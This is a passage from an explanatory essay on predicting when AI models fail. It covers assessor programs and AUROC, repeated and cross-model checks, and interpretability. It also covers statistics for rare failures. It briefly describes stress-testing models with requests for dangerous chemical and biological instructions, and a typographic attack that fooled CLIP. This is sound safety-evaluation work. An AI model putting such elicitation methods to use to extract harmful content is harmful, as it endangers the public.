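|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 printed invoices | 5 | 90 |
| Errors on 100 handwritten invoices | 95 | 10 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

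An office that uses program A can give the handwritten invoices to a clerk, which leaves five errors in the other 900. If it does the same with program B, 90 errors remain, and the error rate is still 10 percent. The office does not need to know why program A fails on handwriting, because using the clerk works equally well even if the reason is very strange.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, make the same point with an example of two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other does better overall but fails at random. They consider the first car safer, because a human driver can take over at night.

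In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 to list the shapes in crowded pictures and state how many there were of each type. For one picture with 173 shapes, it listed all 173 correctly, but its stated counts added up to 188. The list was exact for 20 of the 50 pictures, but the stated counts were wrong for 19 of those 20. A user who knows this can ignore the stated counts and count the list with a few lines of code. Asking for the list first and counting it this way cut the error in the counts by 85 percent.

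### Averages and trends

If new invoices resemble the tested ones, an average score helps an office estimate how many errors to expect, but not which invoices the model will get wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8 percent on an American mathematics competition. That average gives the same estimate for the competition's easiest problem as for its hardest.

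A model's average score on one test is also a poor guide to its average on another. In the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026, a smaller model derived from R1, with 14 billion parameters, scored 90.5 percent on a set of school word problems and 13.3 percent on a set of olympiad problems, although the creators of both sets say that they test mathematical reasoning.

Researchers can use trends across existing models to estimate the average performance of models that don't exist yet. Since 2020, they have known that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work that uses such trends to forecast average scores on sets of tasks. *PACE* (2026) cites studies in which scores on cheap tests partly predicted other outcomes, such as how highly people rated a model compared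 with others.

A developer can therefore estimate roughly how good a larger model will be before paying to train it. But programs A and B would sit at the same point on any such curve. Trends can also flatten. Zhou and colleagues compared the two largest models in each of two families and found that the extra size improved ability only marginally.

### Predicting one answer at a time

To predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, researchers train another program, called an assessor. They give the model thousands of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. The assessor learns from the questions and marks to estimate the model's chance of success on a new question before the model tries it.

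The usual measure of an assessor is AUROC. This is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect assessor scores 1. One that gives every question the model's average accuracy scores 0.5, the same as guessing. An assessor that uses only whether an invoice is handwritten would score 0.97 for program A and 0.5 for program B.

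Zhou and colleagues based their assessor on what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge, with levels from 0 to "5 or more". For example, a story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two scales cover how unusual a question is and how much work it combines. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of five people.

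A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. The actual assessor is a little more elaborate, combining many decision trees that learn from one model's results how the demands affect its success.

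The researchers compared this with two assessors that used the wording of the questions. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words. The table shows AUROC averaged over 15 models, with more accurate models given more weight. For the last two columns, they left whole tasks or whole benchmarks (published sets of test questions) out of the assessor's training.

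| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Wording, through a fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Wording, as averaged word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The demand levels held up best on unfamiliar material. Because many of the scales draw on human psychology, this result suggests that the models' failures depend at least partly on things people already have words for.

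Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. If a user sets aside the 100 questions the assessor rates riskiest, an assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 32 of the 100 errors, and one with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch about 45. Choosing at random would catch 10. Either assessor would be useful, but would miss more than half of the errors.

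Microsoft's web article *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The matching figure for GPT-4o in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.88, but that is for familiar tasks, and the AUROC for new tasks is 0.85. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

The most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, was among the harder ones to predict on new benchmarks. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think prediction gets worse on new material mainly because their questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also note that the collection has very few questions hard enough to challenge the best models, which makes it harder to tell those models' failures from their successes. If they are right, assessors will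 need more varied questions, and harder ones each time models improve.

### Why PredictaBoard found much less

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 combinations of a language model and an assessor. The assessors trained on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, and used only the wording of the questions. Most did little better than chance, and the best reached about 0.7. On a collection of unfamiliar tasks, the results were worse, and different combinations performed best.

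Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions a user could accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20 percent, the best combinations of model and assessor could accept a good share. The share fell sharply at 10 percent, and below 5 percent it was close to zero for every assessor. People may not do better. In a forecasting game the paper cites, people's predictions about GPT-4 were barely better than guessing.

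Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how much their questions vary in difficulty. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 90.5 percent on the school word problems and 13.3 percent on the olympiad problems. On an equal mix of the two, an assessor given only the set each problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.89, though it could not distinguish one olympiad problem from another. Zhou and colleagues' 63 tasks vary much more in difficulty than a single exam does, so some of their 0.84 may come from separating easy tasks from hard ones. That is still useful for deciding which jobs to give a model, but less useful to a person who has one legal question and wants to know whether to trust the answer.

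Researchers are extending these methods to agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses a coding agent's ability and a task's difficulty to predict whether the agent will complete the task, and reports meaningful predictions for tasks left out of the training data. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge one another in much the same way, but *Agent psychometrics* estimates difficulty from how agents performed, not from how hard the task looks to a person.

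### Asking again, or asking another model

If a model's mistakes were random slips, a user could catch many of them by asking twice and comparing the answers. Shi and colleagues tested this on 260 tasks in which a model must click the right place in a screenshot. GPT-6.1 missed the target 23 times. The researchers then compared each click with another click for the same task and flagged any pair that were more than 1.5 percent of the screenshot's longer side apart.

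The alarm, which goes off when two clicks disagree, caught four of GPT-6.1's 23 errors (17 percent) when the second click also came from GPT-6.1, and 14 (61 percent) when it came from Google's Gemini 3.8. It missed the rest because the second click landed in the same wrong place as the first, which happened in 83 percent of the errors with GPT-6.1 and 39 percent with Gemini.

The comparison exaggerates Gemini's advantage because Gemini also flagged more tasks, about 37 of the 260, against about 11 for the repeat run. When the researchers adjusted the two methods to flag the same number of tasks, Gemini caught nine errors and the repeat run caught six. The original estimates are also uncertain because there were only 23 errors. Gemini's true catch rate in that comparison could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 80 percent, and the repeat run's from about 5 to 39 percent.

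The other models in the study also repeated their errors, which makes them more predictable in one respect. Anyone who has seen GPT-6.1 click the wrong button has good reason to expect it to click the same button next time. This repetition is harmful when a user takes agreement between two runs as a sign that the answer is right.

Different models also share some of their mistakes. In another part of the study, models had to find every object in a picture. When GPT-6.1 missed an object in all three of its attempts, a single attempt by either of two other models found it at most 9 percent of the time in photographs and aerial images, and 18 to 26 percent of the time in documents. GPT-6.1 was the best of the three at finding objects, so the objects it missed were presumably hard for any model. A user who has three models check one another will still miss the errors they share.

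Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Shi and colleagues prove that nobody can in general establish this from the answers alone, because two different scenes can produce the same set of answers.

### Finding a failure by looking inside

All these methods depend on someone having tested the model on similar inputs. Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal failures that no test has covered. But circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study addition, usually starts from an output the model has already produced, so it mostly helps explain outputs and seldom helps predict them.

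One older case comes closer to a forecast. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and co-workers examined single units in CLIP, a network that learns from images paired with text. One unit responded to both pictures of piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, which suggested that dollar signs on an unrelated picture would push CLIP towards "piggy bank". The researchers put dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, and CLIP labelled it a piggy bank.

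Ordinary dog photographs would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers presented the result as a demonstration, though, and had not registered a prediction in advance. They also couldn't tell from the unit how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, or what other weaknesses CLIP has. Inspection can show that a particular failure is possible, but ruling out serious failures would require understanding nearly all of the model.

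### What justifies trusting a test?

Suppose the fruit sorter gets 95 percent of its held-out photographs right, and a manager installs it in another packing shed with different lamps. She expects about the same accuracy there. Špelda and Střítecký, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that this expectation is itself a generalisation from experience, made by the manager rather than the machine.

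The sorter's inferences about fruit are distinct from people's inferences about the sorter's surroundings. The 95 percent figure holds in the new shed only if that shed resembles the old one in the ways that affect sorting. Even if the manager has seen the sorter work after earlier moves between sheds, she can conclude that it will work this time only by assuming that this move will be like those.

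Statistical theory can't supply the missing justification. Its guarantees typically require that the training, test and new cases all come from the same source, or at least that their order makes no difference. She can't assume this about the new shed without assuming what she wanted to show. Špelda and Střítecký conclude that nobody can show without circularity that a model will be reliable in new conditions.

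They propose a weaker standard, which they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. The manager can't prove that any method of prediction will work, but she can choose a strategy that will do nearly as well as the best method available to her. She keeps a record of how well several methods have done, and predicts with a weighted average that gives far more weight to the successful ones. If there are $m$ methods and she has made $n$ predictions, her success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

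$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

That is about 8.5 percentage points with ten methods and 1,000 predictions, and less than one point with 100,000 predictions. The proof holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past.

But the guarantee is only relative, so if every sorter fails under the new lamps, the weighted average will fail too. The manager also has to find out afterwards which predictions were right. Špelda and Střítecký are especially concerned with uses where this is difficult, such as reconstructing the climate of the distant past, and with adversaries who create unfamiliar inputs.

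Their argument is sound, but it applies to more than machine learning. Anyone who trusts a tested bridge, a tested drug or a friend also assumes that new conditions will be similar enough to the old ones. The circularity is therefore no reason to think learned systems are less predictable than other things, but it does show that a test score needs a separate argument about the conditions of use. The manager can strengthen that argument by photographing fruit under the new lamps before she relies on the sorter.

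### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test can miss a rare failure even if the conditions stay the same. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of finding none. At ten million requests a day, users would get about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with similar test scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in their expected number of failures at this scale.

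A test with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below one in 1,000, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5 percent when $p = 0.001$, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure (*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, 2026). Statisticians often approximate the 95 percent limit after $n$ trials without a failure as $3/n$, a shortcut called the rule of three. With this method, a tester would need about three billion requests without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a billion requests.

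A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a request that it usually refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, got more information from each test request by measuring this chance. They studied how the largest chance grows as the number of requests increases.

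If $p$ is the chance for the riskiest of $n$ requests, they calculate the score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

For many kinds of behaviour, this score should rise by about the same amount each time $n$ is multiplied by ten. The method fits a straight line to the scores of the ten riskiest test requests and extends it to larger $n$. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

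The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a standard bell curve. A developer who learns that a risk is near one in 60, not one in a million, can act before release, though a tenfold error would be large in most fields.

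Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. In real use, attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and users find new uses for a model.

The straight line can also mislead when a rare kind of request produces quite different results from the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses this case. If one request in 10,000 is unusual, a test with 1,000 requests will probably include none, and the forecast will depend entirely on ordinary requests. But a million later requests will include about 100 unusual ones.

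A developer can still estimate how likely such a surprise is without knowing what it will be. The classic method, which the statistician I. J. Good based on an idea he credited to Alan Turing, is to count the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once, since many of these suggest that there are more to find. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is about 12 in 1,000.

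This estimate applies to a test whose length the developer fixed in advance. In practice, developers check the results as they go and are tempted to stop when the number looks good, which makes the estimate too optimistic. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

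Their method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets in each session that no new kind of failure will appear. Her money grows by 1 percent if none appears and falls by 99 percent if one does. If the chance of a new kind of failure is at least 1 percent throughout, she doesn't make money on average, and she has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. If she reaches it, which takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the chance is now below 1 percent. Li and colleagues combine many sizes of bet and many starting points, so that a few early failures don't ruin the gambler for good.

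On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter limits than a standard version of Good's method that also allows for repeated checking. The limit covers only how often new kinds of failure will occur, not how serious they will be, so a misplaced comma counts the same as a deleted database. The limit holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix as the tasks in actual use, or differ from it in a known way. The developer has to justify that assumption separately, as the manager does when she moves the sorter to another shed.
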